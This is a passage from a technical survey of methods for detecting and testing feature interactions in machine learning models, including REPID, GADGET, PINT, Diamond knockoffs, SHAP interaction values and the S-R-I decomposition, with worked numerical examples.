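Heiß and colleagues' practical example is a boosted tree model of hourly power consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the feature of interest. All six other features interacted with it. None of the interactions passed the 90 percent threshold, though wind speed came close to product-separable at 0.889. Predicted consumption rose when radiation and temperature were both low, which fits heating and lighting, and when both were high, which fits cooling. Heiß and colleagues call this pattern synergistic, but the word here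 describes how the model responds to the two features, not how well they predict.

### Splitting the data into regions

REPID and GADGET, which the previous section used to study correlated features, also start from differences between rows, but they describe an interaction with regions instead of curves. REPID splits the rows on the other features until the feature of interest has similar effect curves within each group. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate it with

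$$F = 0.2x_1-8x_2+8x_2\,[x_1>0]+16x_2\,[x_3=0],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slope in $x_2$ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on $x_1$ and $x_3$. REPID, applied to a random forest trained on 500 rows, split first on $x_3$ and then on $x_1$ in both halves. The splits on $x_3$ removed 83.5 percent of the variation between curves and those on $x_1$ 14 percent. The formula implies 80 and 20 percent, so the ranking was right and the sizes were close.

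One analysis of Titanic passenger data examined how age affected a forest's predicted chance of survival. Sex accounted for 28 percent of the variation between the age curves, class for 17 percent and fare for 13 percent. Splitting the curves into groups by features such as these left 36 percent of the variation unexplained. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance fell steeply from birth until the age of 20 to 30. For women in the upper and middle classes, it stayed high at every age.

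REPID produces different regions for each feature of interest, which is awkward when several features matter. GADGET looks for one set of regions for all of them by choosing the split that most reduces the total variation of their curves. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if the splitting features include every interaction partner, enough splits remove all the variation, and the effects within each region add up. The curves can come from partial dependence, from ALE slopes or from SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features.

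The choice matters when many features interact. In a simulation with 1,000 rows, the slope of $x_1$ depended on nested conditions on four other features, which defined five regions. On a boosted tree model, GADGET made the right second and third splits in 93 percent of repetitions with ALE, in 90 percent with partial dependence and in 87 percent with SHAP values recomputed after every split. Without recomputing the SHAP values, it did so in 10 percent. A SHAP value divides a three-way interaction among its three features, so each feature's curve shows only a third of it, and the gain from a further split looks too small. Recomputing fixes this but takes longer. With ALE, GADGET split too often, producing a median of seven regions instead of five.

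Regions suit interactions with a yes/no feature, such as whether a day is a working day. The curves from SAILS are more useful for gradual interactions, such as $\sin(\pi x_1x_3)$, which regions can only approximate in steps. Regions are more useful for deep hierarchies of conditions, because each split reduces the order of the interactions left inside a region, whereas SAILS must assume that all interactions are pairwise.

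### Searching over many features

Every method so far requires choosing which sets of features to examine. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, 166 million triples and 41 billion sets of four. The main pruning rule, which ArchDetect uses for merging, is that a set can interact jointly only if all its pairs do. If a test of all 499,500 pairs finds 50 that interact, at most 130 triples can have all three of their pairs among those 50.

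The rule holds for the model itself but can fail for measures computed from it. When $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are independent and each averages zero, the term $15x_4x_5x_6$ vanishes from the partial dependence of every pair, so a search that prunes on the pairwise H-statistic would discard the triple. Squared four-point differences taken in several contexts do not cancel in this way. A stricter shortcut considers only features that have effects of their own. It avoids even the search over pairs, but it fails on Model C and on XOR, where neither feature has an effect of its own.

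Giles Hooker's 2004 algorithm, as Herbinger and colleagues describe it, looks for interactions of any order and draws them as a variable interaction network, with features as points and interactions as links. For $\sin(x_1+x_2)+x_1x_3$, links join $x_1$ to $x_2$ and $x_1$ to $x_3$. Features without a link between them can go in separate terms, so the network shows how the function splits into a sum. It does not show how strong an interaction is or how it affects the prediction. If the network links only pairs of features, it also cannot distinguish $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3$ from $x_1x_2x_3$, since both give a triangle.

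Many methods detect only pairwise interactions. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) adds only selected pairs to an additive model, to recover some of the accuracy that such models lose without interactions. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) queries a trained black-box model to screen out unnecessary interactions, then fits a functional ANOVA model with the rest. *ORACLE* (2025) lays a grid over the inputs of a neural network and uses it to compute tables of separate effects and pairwise interactions. On simulated problems it recovered the true interactions more accurately than sampled SHAP-type methods, but it is meant for data with a low to medium number of features.

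Whether interactions among hundreds of features can be computed in practice depends on the type of model. Woodelf++ computed the interaction terms of a tree ensemble with 397 features in under five minutes. For neural networks, the Hessian can be used, but the computation per row grows with the square of the number of features. Najafi and colleagues acknowledge that the full table can be impossible to compute for large inputs, and suggest restricting it to the parts that matter most to the model. For a black-box model with 1,000 features, ArchDetect needs about a million predictions to explain a single input.

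Going beyond that requires an assumption about the function. *Learning non-smooth sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (Tyagi and Vybiral, 2018) assumes that it is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few features. The paper's randomised algorithms recover these unknown sets of features by querying the function at specially constructed points. These points need not resemble real data, so when features are correlated, the result may describe the model's behaviour in regions where it had no training data.

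The most common remedy for images is to reduce the number of features first. Tsang and colleagues divide each image into segments and blank out whole segments. With 50 segments, ArchDetect needs 2,552 predictions, compared with about 2.5 billion for the individual pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The method then can't detect interactions between pixels in the same segment, so which interactions it can find depends on how the image was segmented.

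## Statistical tests for interactions

A search over many feature pairs produces a long list of interaction scores, almost none of them exactly zero, and the analyst has to decide which ones reflect real interactions. Sorokina and colleagues showed that a purely additive function can get a positive score. They spread two features evenly between −10 and 10 and used the additive target $x_1^3+x_2^3$. RuleFit, the software for Friedman and Popescu's method, estimated an interaction strength of 0.0243. When they deleted every point at which both features were positive, the estimate rose to 0.0824, although the target had not changed.

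To judge a score like 0.08, we need to know what scores occur when there is no interaction. A statistical test takes the absence of an interaction as its null hypothesis and estimates the p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. A test makes a type I error when it reports an interaction that does not exist. Its power is the probability that it detects a real interaction.

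### No interaction in what?

The null hypothesis can be about the fitted model $F$ or about the process that produced the data. In the second case it concerns $F^*(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$, the best possible prediction:

$$F = f_{\setminus j}+f_{\setminus k}\qquad\text{or}\qquad F^* = f_{\setminus j}+f_{\setminus k}$$

A statistical test adds little when the question is about the fitted model itself, because one non-zero four-point difference proves that $F$ is not additive, and nearly every forest or neural network will have one somewhere. An auditor of the model should therefore measure how large the interaction is rather than test whether it exists.

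The hypothesis about the data is harder to test, because nobody can query $F^*$. Noise, gaps in the data and biases of the training algorithm can all create an interaction in $F$ that $F^*$ lacks. A test has to estimate how much apparent interaction these would produce if $F^*$ had no interaction.

### Friedman and Popescu's parametric bootstrap

Friedman and Popescu do this by running the same algorithm on artificial data that resemble the real data but contain no interactions:

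1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the data. They limit every tree to a single split, so that no rule can combine two features.
2. Subtract its predictions from the real outcomes, shuffle these residuals among the rows, and add them back to the additive predictions.
3. Train the full model on the artificial outcomes, with the same settings as the original, and compute H.
4. Repeat, and compare the original H with the values from the artificial data.

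The artificial outcome for row $i$ is

$$\tilde y_i = F_A(x_i) + \big(y_{p(i)} - F_A(x_{p(i)})\big),$$

where $p$ is a random reordering of the rows. Suppose the additive model predicts 300 for a house that sold for 310 and 200 for one that sold for 185. The residuals are +10 and −15. If the shuffle swaps them, the artificial prices are 285 and 210. For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 and −1, residuals make no sense, so the procedure draws each label at random with probability $(1+F_A)/2$ of a 1, cut off at 0 and 1.

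The artificial data keep each row's feature values, which preserves any correlation between features. If correlated features cause the algorithm to fit spurious interactions, it should also fit them in the artificial data, so the real H has to exceed a higher threshold. The artificial data also preserve the one-feature effects, as far as the additive model captures them.

Friedman and Popescu's charts, based on ten artificial data sets, show a visible excess wherever H is more than one standard deviation above the artificial average. This threshold is lenient, since H would exceed it by chance about one time in six if the values are roughly normal. Ten runs are also too few to reach a p-value of 0.05 by counting. Even if the real H exceeds all ten artificial values, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs.

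The procedure can detect an interaction where there is none. Sorokina and colleagues generated five data sets from $x_1^2+x_2^2$ without noise and used 50 artificial data sets for each. In three of the five, RuleFit's estimate lay more than three standard deviations from its average estimate on the artificial data. One possible reason is that the artificial data come from the fitted $F_A$, a sum of small steps, rather than from the smooth true function. The full model may make different errors on the two, and with so little noise even a small difference could look significant.

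### Comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one

Sorokina and colleagues avoid measuring interactions in the fitted function at all. They train one model freely and a second model that cannot combine $x_i$ with $x_j$. If the restricted model, $R_{ij}$, predicts new data much worse, the two features interact. The score is the difference in error,

$$I_{ij} = \text{stRMSE}(R_{ij}) - \text{stRMSE}(F),$$

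where stRMSE is the root mean squared error on test data divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. (The paper's formula has the two terms the other way round, but its text and charts treat a positive score as evidence of interaction.) They train the unrestricted model ten times with different random seeds and count a score as significant if it exceeds three standard deviations of the ten errors.

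A single tree cannot forbid one interaction without damaging the rest of the model. Two features $A$ and $B$ can interact in a tree only if both appear on the same branch, so banning each feature from branches that have already used the other prevents the interaction. But if $A$ matters more than $B$, the tree will probably split on $A$ at the top, which bans $B$ everywhere. The error then rises even if the effects of $A$ and $B$ are purely additive. Averaging many such trees does not help, because most of them will also start with $A$.

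Additive Groves adds up several trees and trains each on the residuals of the others, so one tree can model $A$ and another $B$. To keep $x_i$ and $x_j$ from interacting, the algorithm builds two candidates for each tree, one without $x_i$ and one without $x_j$, and keeps whichever predicts better on rows left out of the training sample. Restricting an interaction among $k$ features requires $k$ candidates for each tree.

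They tested this on

$$\pi^{x_1x_2}\sqrt{2x_3}-x_2x_7-\frac{x_9\sqrt{x_7}}{x_{10}\sqrt{x_8}}+\log(x_3+x_5)-\arcsin(x_4)$$

with 1,000 rows for training. A preliminary step removed $x_6$, which is not in the formula, and $x_8$, which has almost no influence. Eight of the 28 remaining pairs interact. The method found six of them, one only barely, and reported no false ones. It missed the pairs $(x_3,x_5)$ and $(x_7,x_{10})$, because $x_5$ and $x_{10}$ vary so little that their interactions hardly affect accuracy. A non-significant result therefore means that the interaction doesn't improve predictions much on this data, not that it is absent.

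The test can miss interactions when features are correlated. Suppose $x_i$ interacts with $x_j$, and $x_k$ is nearly a copy of $x_j$. When the algorithm bans the combination of $x_i$ and $x_j$, the model uses $x_k$ instead of $x_j$, and the error does not rise. The same happens in reverse when it bans $x_i$ with $x_k$, so the test misses the interaction. Sorokina and colleagues therefore first remove every feature whose removal lowers accuracy by at most three standard deviations. They acknowledge that the result depends on the order of removal, because when two features are identical, the procedure removes whichever it considers first.

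Their most interesting result on real data was that year interacted with latitude and longitude in predicting the number of house finches in the north-eastern United States. An eye disease had been spreading slowly across the region, so the effect of location changed from year to year.

### Tests built into random forests

The threshold of three standard deviations is a rule of thumb. Lucas Mentch and Giles Hooker developed tests with a formal statistical basis in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014). *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) explains that these tests rely on a central limit theorem for forests, which allows confidence intervals around individual predictions, and that they adapt Hooker's functional ANOVA for hypothesis testing.

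In the simplest case, we choose a grid of values for two features and collect the forest's four-point differences over the grid in a list $d$. In an additive function, all of them are zero. If the predictions are approximately normal, so are the differences, and

$$T = d^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}d$$

follows a known distribution, the chi-squared, when the true average of every difference is zero. Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance of the differences. A large $T$ means that the differences are too far from zero to be chance.

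The weak point of the test is the covariance estimate $\hat\Sigma$. A ten-by-ten grid has 81 independent differences, and their covariance matrix has 3,321 distinct entries to estimate. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* notes that variance estimates become unstable when a test uses many points, so Mentch and Hooker used random projections. These replace the differences with a few random combinations of them, whose covariance is much easier to estimate.

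This approach needs no artificial data, but the theorem describes how forests vary around their own average prediction, which can differ from the truth. With enough data, a formally correct test would therefore also detect the slight false interactions that Inglis and colleagues found in forests.

### Shuffling the outcome: PINT

Herbinger and colleagues designed their permutation-based procedure, PINT, to screen features before GADGET splits the data into regions. It works with any model and tests whether a feature interacts with any others, but does not identify which ones. The score measures how much a feature's effect curves vary from row to row, and is zero when the feature does not interact.

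1. Shuffle the outcomes among the rows, so that no feature has any relation to the outcome.
2. Retrain the model and compute the score for every feature.
3. Do this 100 times.
4. Keep a feature if its score in the original model exceeds the 96th smallest of its 100 shuffled scores, which corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent.

The test uses the same 100 retrained models for every feature. Shuffling the feature instead would require a separate set of models for each feature. It would also destroy the feature's correlation with the others, so false interactions caused by correlation would be counted as real.

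Like the bootstrap, PINT keeps the features' joint distribution. Unlike the bootstrap, it destroys the one-feature effects along with the interactions. The shuffled data represent a world in which nothing matters, and Herbinger and colleagues point out that this is only one of infinitely many worlds without interactions. For this reason they call PINT a detection procedure and not a formal test. They prove that its type I error is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and

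$$\varepsilon = \max_{t>0}\Big[P\big(\text{score on real data}>t\big)-P\big(\text{score on shuffled data}>t\big)\Big]$$

for a feature that does not interact. The extra term is zero if the algorithm is no more likely to invent an interaction in the real data than in the shuffled data. They expect this to hold in most cases, because an algorithm with real effects to learn spends less effort on noise.

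Their simulations mostly support this. Each run fitted a support vector machine to 500 rows with four independent features and the target $\beta x_1x_2$ plus noise, with 1,000 runs per setting. With $\beta=0$, PINT flagged each feature in about 5 percent of runs, as it should. As $\beta$ rose to 3, the detection rate for $x_1$ and $x_2$ approached 100 percent, while false alarms for $x_3$ and $x_4$ fell to zero. The model learned to ignore $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the original data but still picked up chance effects from them in the shuffled data, which set the threshold too high for them to be flagged.

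PINT also avoided GADGET's mistake in the earlier example, where GADGET split on $x_3$, a near copy of $x_2$. In 30 repetitions, PINT never selected $x_3$ or the irrelevant $x_4$, and it always selected the interacting features $x_1$ and $x_2$, except for a few misses with accumulated local effects.

Herbinger and colleagues made PINT fail with a small change, setting $x_3$ to $e^{x_2}$ plus a little noise and using the target $\beta x_1e^{x_2}$ plus noise. The model learns the simple product $x_1x_3$ because it is easier to learn than the true curved interaction, so PINT flags $x_3$ far more often than 5 percent of the time. Comparing against shuffled data doesn't prevent this, because the shuffled data contain no interaction that the algorithm could assign to the wrong feature. The false alarm rate also exceeded 5 percent when the true function was nonlinear and $x_2$ and $x_3$ were highly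 correlated, and partial dependence did worst as interactions grew stronger.

### Many pairs at once: false discovery rates and knockoffs

Testing every pair also produces false alarms. Suppose 20 irrelevant features are added to the ten-feature function above, in which 11 pairs interact, counting every pair within a higher-order interaction. The 30 features form 435 pairs, of which 424 do not interact. A perfectly calibrated test at the 5 percent level would flag about 21 of those 424 pairs. Even if it also found all 11 real interactions, about two thirds of the pairs it flagged would be false alarms.

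The false discovery rate is the expected share of false entries in a list of reported interactions. The standard way to control it, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, needs a p-value for every pair, and getting these by retraining takes a lot of computation. Reporting just one pair out of 435 at a rate of 0.2 requires a p-value of at most 0.2/435. If the p-value is computed by counting results from retrained models, that takes at least 2,174 of them.

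*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Diamond, a method for finding interactions without p-values. It trains one model on the real features and an equal number of fake ones called knockoffs. Interactions that involve a knockoff must be false, so their number shows how many false interactions to expect among the real features.

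A knockoff $\tilde X_j$ has to satisfy two conditions. First, swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns the same. Second, the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features already provide, which holds if the program generates them without looking at the outcome. For normally distributed features with covariance $\Sigma$, the two sets of columns together have covariance

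$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma & \Sigma-\mathrm{diag}(s)\\ \Sigma-\mathrm{diag}(s) & \Sigma\end{pmatrix}$$

where the numbers $s$ control how much each knockoff differs from its original. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and $s$ is 0.8 for both. The knockoff of $x_1$ then has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_2$, exactly as $x_1$ does, but only 0.2 with $x_1$ itself. For other distributions, Diamond uses programs that learn to generate knockoffs from the data.

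#### Removing the separate effects

Diamond scores the pairs with existing measures, such as averaged second derivatives for neural networks and SHAP interaction values for trees. Counting knockoffs on the raw scores does not work. Chen and colleagues found that two features that matter individually tend to get a high interaction score even when they do not interact. Knockoffs rarely matter individually, so their pairs score too low to represent the pairs of real features that do not interact.

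The remedy in an earlier method from the same group, by Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, was to divide a pair's score by the square root of the product of the two features' separate scores. A pair with a score of 0.6 whose features score 9 and 4 then gets 0.6/6 = 0.1, the same as a pair with a score of 0.1 whose features both score 1. Diamond replaces the division with a regression. It models the raw score $r_{ij}$ as

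$$r_{ij} = \big[h_i(r_i)+h_j(r_j)\big] + c_{ij} + s_{ij} + \text{noise},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the separate scores, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are smooth curves, and $c_{ij}$ captures biases of particular features that have nothing to do with the outcome. What the regression leaves unexplained serves as the estimate of $s_{ij}$, the non-additive part. If two features of a given importance usually produce a score of 0.6 and one pair scores 0.9, that pair keeps 0.3. This relies on most pairs not interacting, since otherwise the usual score would itself contain interactions.

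#### Choosing the threshold

Chen and colleagues borrowed the counting rule from research on pairs of linked protein fragments. Among the pairs above some threshold, a false pair of real features can arise in two ways. If one feature matters and the other does not, the irrelevant one could equally well have been a knockoff, so for every such pair we expect one with a knockoff. If neither matters, each could equally well have been a knockoff, so for every such pair we expect three with at least one knockoff, of which one consists of two knockoffs. With $a$ false pairs of the first kind and $b$ of the second, we expect $a+3b$ pairs with at least one knockoff and $b$ with two. The number of false pairs, $a+b$, is therefore the first count minus twice the second, and the estimated rate is

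$$\frac{\#\{\text{at least one knockoff}\}-2\,\#\{\text{two knockoffs}\}}{\#\{\text{real pairs}\}}$$

Diamond takes the lowest threshold at which the estimated false discovery rate is no higher than the target. For example, suppose the target is 0.2 and 50 real pairs pass a threshold, along with 14 pairs that contain a knockoff, 3 of which are made of two knockoffs. The estimate is (14 − 2 × 3)/50 = 0.16, which is acceptable. If 60 real pairs and 20 pairs with a knockoff pass a lower threshold, and 3 of the 20 are again made of two knockoffs, the estimate is (20 − 2 × 3)/60 = 0.23, which is too high.

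#### How well Diamond works

The simulations used ten functions with interactions of different shapes and orders. Each data set had 20,000 rows, half for training and half for testing, and 30 features, of which only the first ten affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times with a target false discovery rate of 0.2. Diamond controlled the rate with every type of model. Without the regression step, it failed to do so. An ordinary neural network and a transformer designed for tables found the most real interactions, while a convolutional network, which is meant for images, found fewer.

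Three simpler methods also failed. Two used permutation p-values, one with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the other with a stricter variant of it. The third estimated a false discovery rate for each feature and gave each pair the higher of its two features' rates. This treats any two important features as an interacting pair, which is wrong for Model A, where size and location both matter but their effects add.

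These results are good, but all 30 features were statistically independent, so the simulations did not test whether the knockoffs could imitate dependence between features, which is their purpose. A robustness check has the same problem. Chen and colleagues replaced the knockoffs with randomly shuffled copies of the features, which they describe as invalid, and found that Diamond still controlled the false discovery rate. But shuffled copies of independent features satisfy both knockoff conditions almost exactly, so the check doesn't show that Diamond tolerates bad knockoffs. Diamond's control of the rate is also supported by these simulations, not by a proof, because its counting rule for pairs differs from the one in the original knockoff theory for single features.

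Chen and colleagues then applied Diamond to three biomedical data sets:

| Data | Rows and features | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Progression of diabetes | 442 patients, 10 features | Body mass index with triglycerides, in three types of model |
| DNA sequences that switch genes on in fruit fly embryos | 7,809 sequences, 36 features | Of the top five pairs, 3 to 5 were known physical interactions, except in one type of model |
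| Deaths among US adults | 14,407 people, 35 measurements | Three of the top ten pairs had support in the literature |

The fruit fly result is the most convincing, because biologists had compiled the list of known interactions beforehand. Neither permutation method ranked any of these interactions in its top five. The support from the literature is weaker. For the diabetes pair, Chen and colleagues cite studies in which high body mass index and high triglycerides both go with a higher risk, but this would also be true if the effects were additive. For another pair, blood pressure and high-density lipoprotein, they cite a correlation between the two features, which is dependence, not interaction.

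They explain several of the remaining pairs as transitive: if $A$ interacts with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, then $A$ and $C$ may appear to interact. They count these as genuine non-additive interactions. Under the definition used here, $A$ and $C$ need not interact, as the example $\sin(x_1+x_2)+x_1x_3$ showed. Some of the transitive pairs may be false discoveries.

### Why the p-values from SAILS are only a heuristic

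SAILS reports p-values without retraining anything. It uses an F-test, a standard test in regression, to check whether the curves it fits to the model's slopes are flat, and combines the p-values from the $K$ intervals with their harmonic mean,

$$p = \frac{K}{\frac1{p_1}+\dots+\frac1{p_K}},$$

which the smallest values dominate. If one of 19 intervals gives 0.001 and the others 0.5, the result is 0.018. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction across features follows.

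Heiß and colleagues describe the outcome as a heuristic for several reasons. The F-test assumes that the data scatter around the curve with independent, normally distributed errors. The slopes have no such errors because they come from the model, which always returns the same number for the same query. The standard test also does not account for the smoothing's penalty on wiggly curves, and SAILS uses the harmonic mean directly instead of converting it into an exact p-value.

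The larger problem for interpretation is that the null hypothesis is about the fitted model. For the model of power consumption in Tetouan, the p-values ranged from about $10^{-10}$ for wind speed to $10^{-250}$. These p-values don't measure how certain it is that solar radiation and wind speed interact in the city's actual demand. A different sample of hours, or a different model, could have produced different interactions. Since the slopes contain no noise, the p-value mostly reflects how many rows the analyst queried and how closely smooth curves fit the slopes. The simulations show that 0.05 works reasonably well as a cut-off for sorting features, which is the only use claimed for it.

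### What each test costs and assumes

| Method | Null hypothesis concerns | Models to train | Requirement for the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric bootstrap | The data | One additive model, plus one full model per artificial data set | Dependence allowed, if the additive model fits well |
| Additive Groves | The data | Ten unrestricted, plus one per pair | No near-copies |
| Random forest tests | The average forest | One forest | Enough data near the grid points |
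| PINT | The data | The original, plus 100 | No false interaction that is easier to learn than the real one |
| Diamond | The data | One, with twice as many features | Accurate knockoffs |
| SAILS | The fitted model | The original, plus small additive models of its slopes | Mostly pairwise interactions |

For 30 features, Additive Groves would train 445 models, each an average of 100 smaller ones, unless the preliminary step removes some features. The bootstrap can test every pair with the same few models, but it has to recompute H on each of them, which may take longer than training if the data set is large. With many features, Diamond needs the least computation to test the data, but generating its knockoffs is difficult because it requires a good model of how all the features depend on one another.

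### Why these tests do not detect redundancy

Every null hypothesis in the table is a form of additivity. Apart from the usual 5 percent of false alarms, a correct test should therefore find no interaction in Model A, even in the town where size and location are heavily redundant. Failing to find an interaction is therefore not evidence that two features contribute independently.

Several of these methods go further and deliberately remove the effect of shared information. The bootstrap and PINT preserve the correlation between features so that it does not count as interaction, and knockoffs imitate that correlation for the same reason. Redundancy affects Additive Groves only in the preliminary step, which deletes features that others can replace.

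A significant result does not distinguish synergy from substitution, since AND and OR both violate additivity. Chen and colleagues label some of their fruit fly pairs as synergistic, repressive or alternative. They read these patterns from plots of the fitted network after the test had selected the pairs, so the labels describe how the network combines its inputs. In the repressive pair, for example, a high level of the protein Twist weakens the contribution of the protein Snail. A test for redundancy would need $v(1,2)=v(1)+v(2)$ as its null hypothesis and estimates of how well each feature predicts the outcome without the other.

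## Synergy, redundancy and independence from SHAP values

Ittner and colleagues proposed the S-R-I decomposition, which measures redundancy as well as synergy. For each pair of features, it divides one feature's contribution to the predictions into a part that comes from interaction with the other feature (synergy), a part that duplicates the other feature's contribution (redundancy) and a remainder (independence). These definitions are based on contributions to a model's output and can disagree with definitions based on explained variance.

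### SHAP values and SHAP interaction values

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features, giving each feature a contribution. The idea comes from game theory: in 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $p$ features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

Let $f_x(T)$ be the expected prediction for row $x$ when only the features in the set $T$ are known. Revealing one more feature changes this expectation, and the size of the change can depend on which features are already known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ averages the change over all orders in which the features could be revealed:

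$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\not\ni i}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\big[f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $i$.

With two features, there are only two orders in which to reveal them. In Model B, with the four kinds of house equally common and prices in thousands, the average price is 250 and a big house in a good location costs 400. Revealing location first raises the expected price from 250 to 300, and revealing it after size raises the price from 325 to 400. Location's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 50 and 75, which is 62.5. The same calculation gives 87.5 for size, and the two values add up to 150, the difference between this house's price and the average.

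Location adds more once the size is known, which is the interaction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values to separate it from the rest:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{T\not\ni i,j}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-2)!}{2\,(p-1)!}\big[f_x(T\cup\{i,j\})-f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T\cup\{j\})+f_x(T)\big]$$

The bracket is a four-point difference computed on expected predictions instead of single predictions. For the big house in a good location, it is 400 − 300 − 325 + 250 = 25. The 2 in the denominator splits this equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$, so each is 12.5. Subtracting a feature's interaction values from its SHAP value leaves its main effect, $\Phi_{ii}$, which is 50 for location and 75 for size.

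| House | Price | SHAP value of location | SHAP value of size | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, big | 400 | +62.5 | +87.5 | +12.5 |
| good, small | 200 | +37.5 | −87.5 | −12.5 |
| bad, big | 250 | −62.5 | +62.5 | −12.5 |
| bad, small | 150 | −37.5 | −62.5 | +12.5 |

Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so evaluating the sums directly is impractical for a large model. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an exact algorithm for tree ensembles. Its running time is proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of features, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the trees' depth.

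SHAP interaction values are good at finding non-additivity. Oh compared them with the H-statistic on seven simulated problems, each with eight features and at least one interaction, after fitting several types of model to 3,000 rows. Averaged over the test rows, the SHAP interaction values of tree models ranked the true pairs first in every problem. The H-statistic did the same for random forests, but only 54 percent of its top-ranked pairs were real for boosted trees and only 15 percent for neural networks. The H-statistic's small denominators are a likely cause of these errors.

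### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The definition of $f_x(T)$ leaves open what to do with the features outside $T$. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, list the three usual choices:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:}\quad & F(x_T,\,x'_{\setminus T})\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & E\big[F(x_T,\,X_{\setminus T})\big]\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & E\big[F(X)\mid X_T=x_T\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline version replaces the unknown features with fixed reference values $x'$. The marginal version draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known features, so it is the partial dependence function. The conditional version averages over rows that have the known values. When the features are statistically independent, the marginal and conditional versions are equal.

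Marginal and conditional SHAP can differ a lot when features are dependent. One example is a big house in a good location under additive Model A, in the town where big houses cluster in good locations. Marginal SHAP attributes 25 to the location and 50 to the size, which follow directly from the model's price differences, and its interaction value is zero. Conditional SHAP uses the average prices of actual houses. It attributes 32.5 to the location and 42.5 to the size, because a good location makes it likely that the house is big. Its interaction value is −22.5, half of the false interaction of −45 that the functional ANOVA formulas gave for this house.

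*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional one as true to the data, and argues that neither is right in general. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. According to *shapr* (2025), which presents a package for conditional values, almost all packages compute only marginal ones.

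The marginal version is the right one for detecting interaction in the sense of non-additivity, because if two features do not interact in the model, every bracket in the formula for $\Phi_{ij}$ is zero, whatever the correlation between them. Oh's simulations also support the marginal version. In a problem with two inputs correlated at 0.8, drawing replacement values from similar rows made Oh's own four-point method worse at finding the true pair.

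### The S-R-I decomposition

Ittner and colleagues summarize these single-row values over the whole data set. They collect a feature's SHAP values over all $n$ rows in a vector, $p_i = (\phi_i(x^{(1)}),\dots,\phi_i(x^{(n)}))$, and a pair's interaction values in another, $p_{ij}$. Large contributions make a feature's vector longer. If two features' contributions rise and fall together, their vectors point in similar directions.

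The decomposition then uses projection. The projection of one vector onto another is the multiple of the second that is closest to the first, and what remains of the first is perpendicular to the second.

1. Project $p_i$ on the interaction vector. The result is the synergy vector:
$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle p_i,p_{ij}\rangle}{\lVert p_{ij}\rVert^2}\,p_{ij}$$
2. Subtract it to get the part of the contribution that does not follow the interaction, $a_{ij} = p_i - s_{ij}$. Do the same for the other feature to get $a_{ji}$.
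3. Project $a_{ij}$ on $a_{ji}$. The result is the redundancy vector:
$$r_{ij} = \frac{\langle a_{ij},a_{ji}\rangle}{\lVert a_{ji}\rVert^2}\,a_{ji}$$
4. What is left, $e_{ij} = a_{ij}-r_{ij}$, is the independence vector.

The three ratios compare the squared lengths of these vectors with that of the feature's whole contribution:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\lVert s_{ij}\rVert^2}{\lVert p_i\rVert^2},\qquad R_{ij} = \frac{\lVert r_{ij}\rVert^2}{\lVert p_i\rVert^2},\qquad I_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert^2}{\lVert p_i\rVert^2}$$

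Synergy, redundancy and independence add up to 1 by Pythagoras' theorem. Step 1 splits $p_i$ into two perpendicular parts, so $\lVert p_i\rVert^2 = \lVert s_{ij}\rVert^2+\lVert a_{ij}\rVert^2$. Step 3 splits $a_{ij}$ in the same way, so $\lVert a_{ij}\rVert^2 = \lVert r_{ij}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{ij}\rVert^2$.

For Model B, the columns of the table above are the vectors. Projecting location's column on the interaction column gives the interaction column, which has a squared length of 625. Location's column has a squared length of 10,625, so its synergy with size is 625/10,625, or 5.9 percent. Size has the same synergy vector, but size's column has a squared length of 23,125, so its synergy with location is 2.7 percent. Subtracting the synergy leaves ±50 for location and ±75 for size. These two vectors are at right angles because the four kinds of house are equally common, so the redundancy is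 zero and the rest of each feature's contribution is independence.

### Why the two directions differ

Synergy is asymmetric because the interaction between two features makes up a larger share of the smaller contribution. BCG Gamma, which published the method in the open-source library FACET, gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular health from age and gender. If age contributes more than gender, age has less synergy with gender than gender has with age.

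BCG Gamma gives a similar explanation for redundancy, which the formulas do not support. In its example, house size contains most of the information in the number of bedrooms but not the reverse, so the number of bedrooms should have the higher redundancy. However, the definitions above imply

$$R_{ij} = (1-S_{ij})\cos^2(a_{ij},a_{ji}),$$

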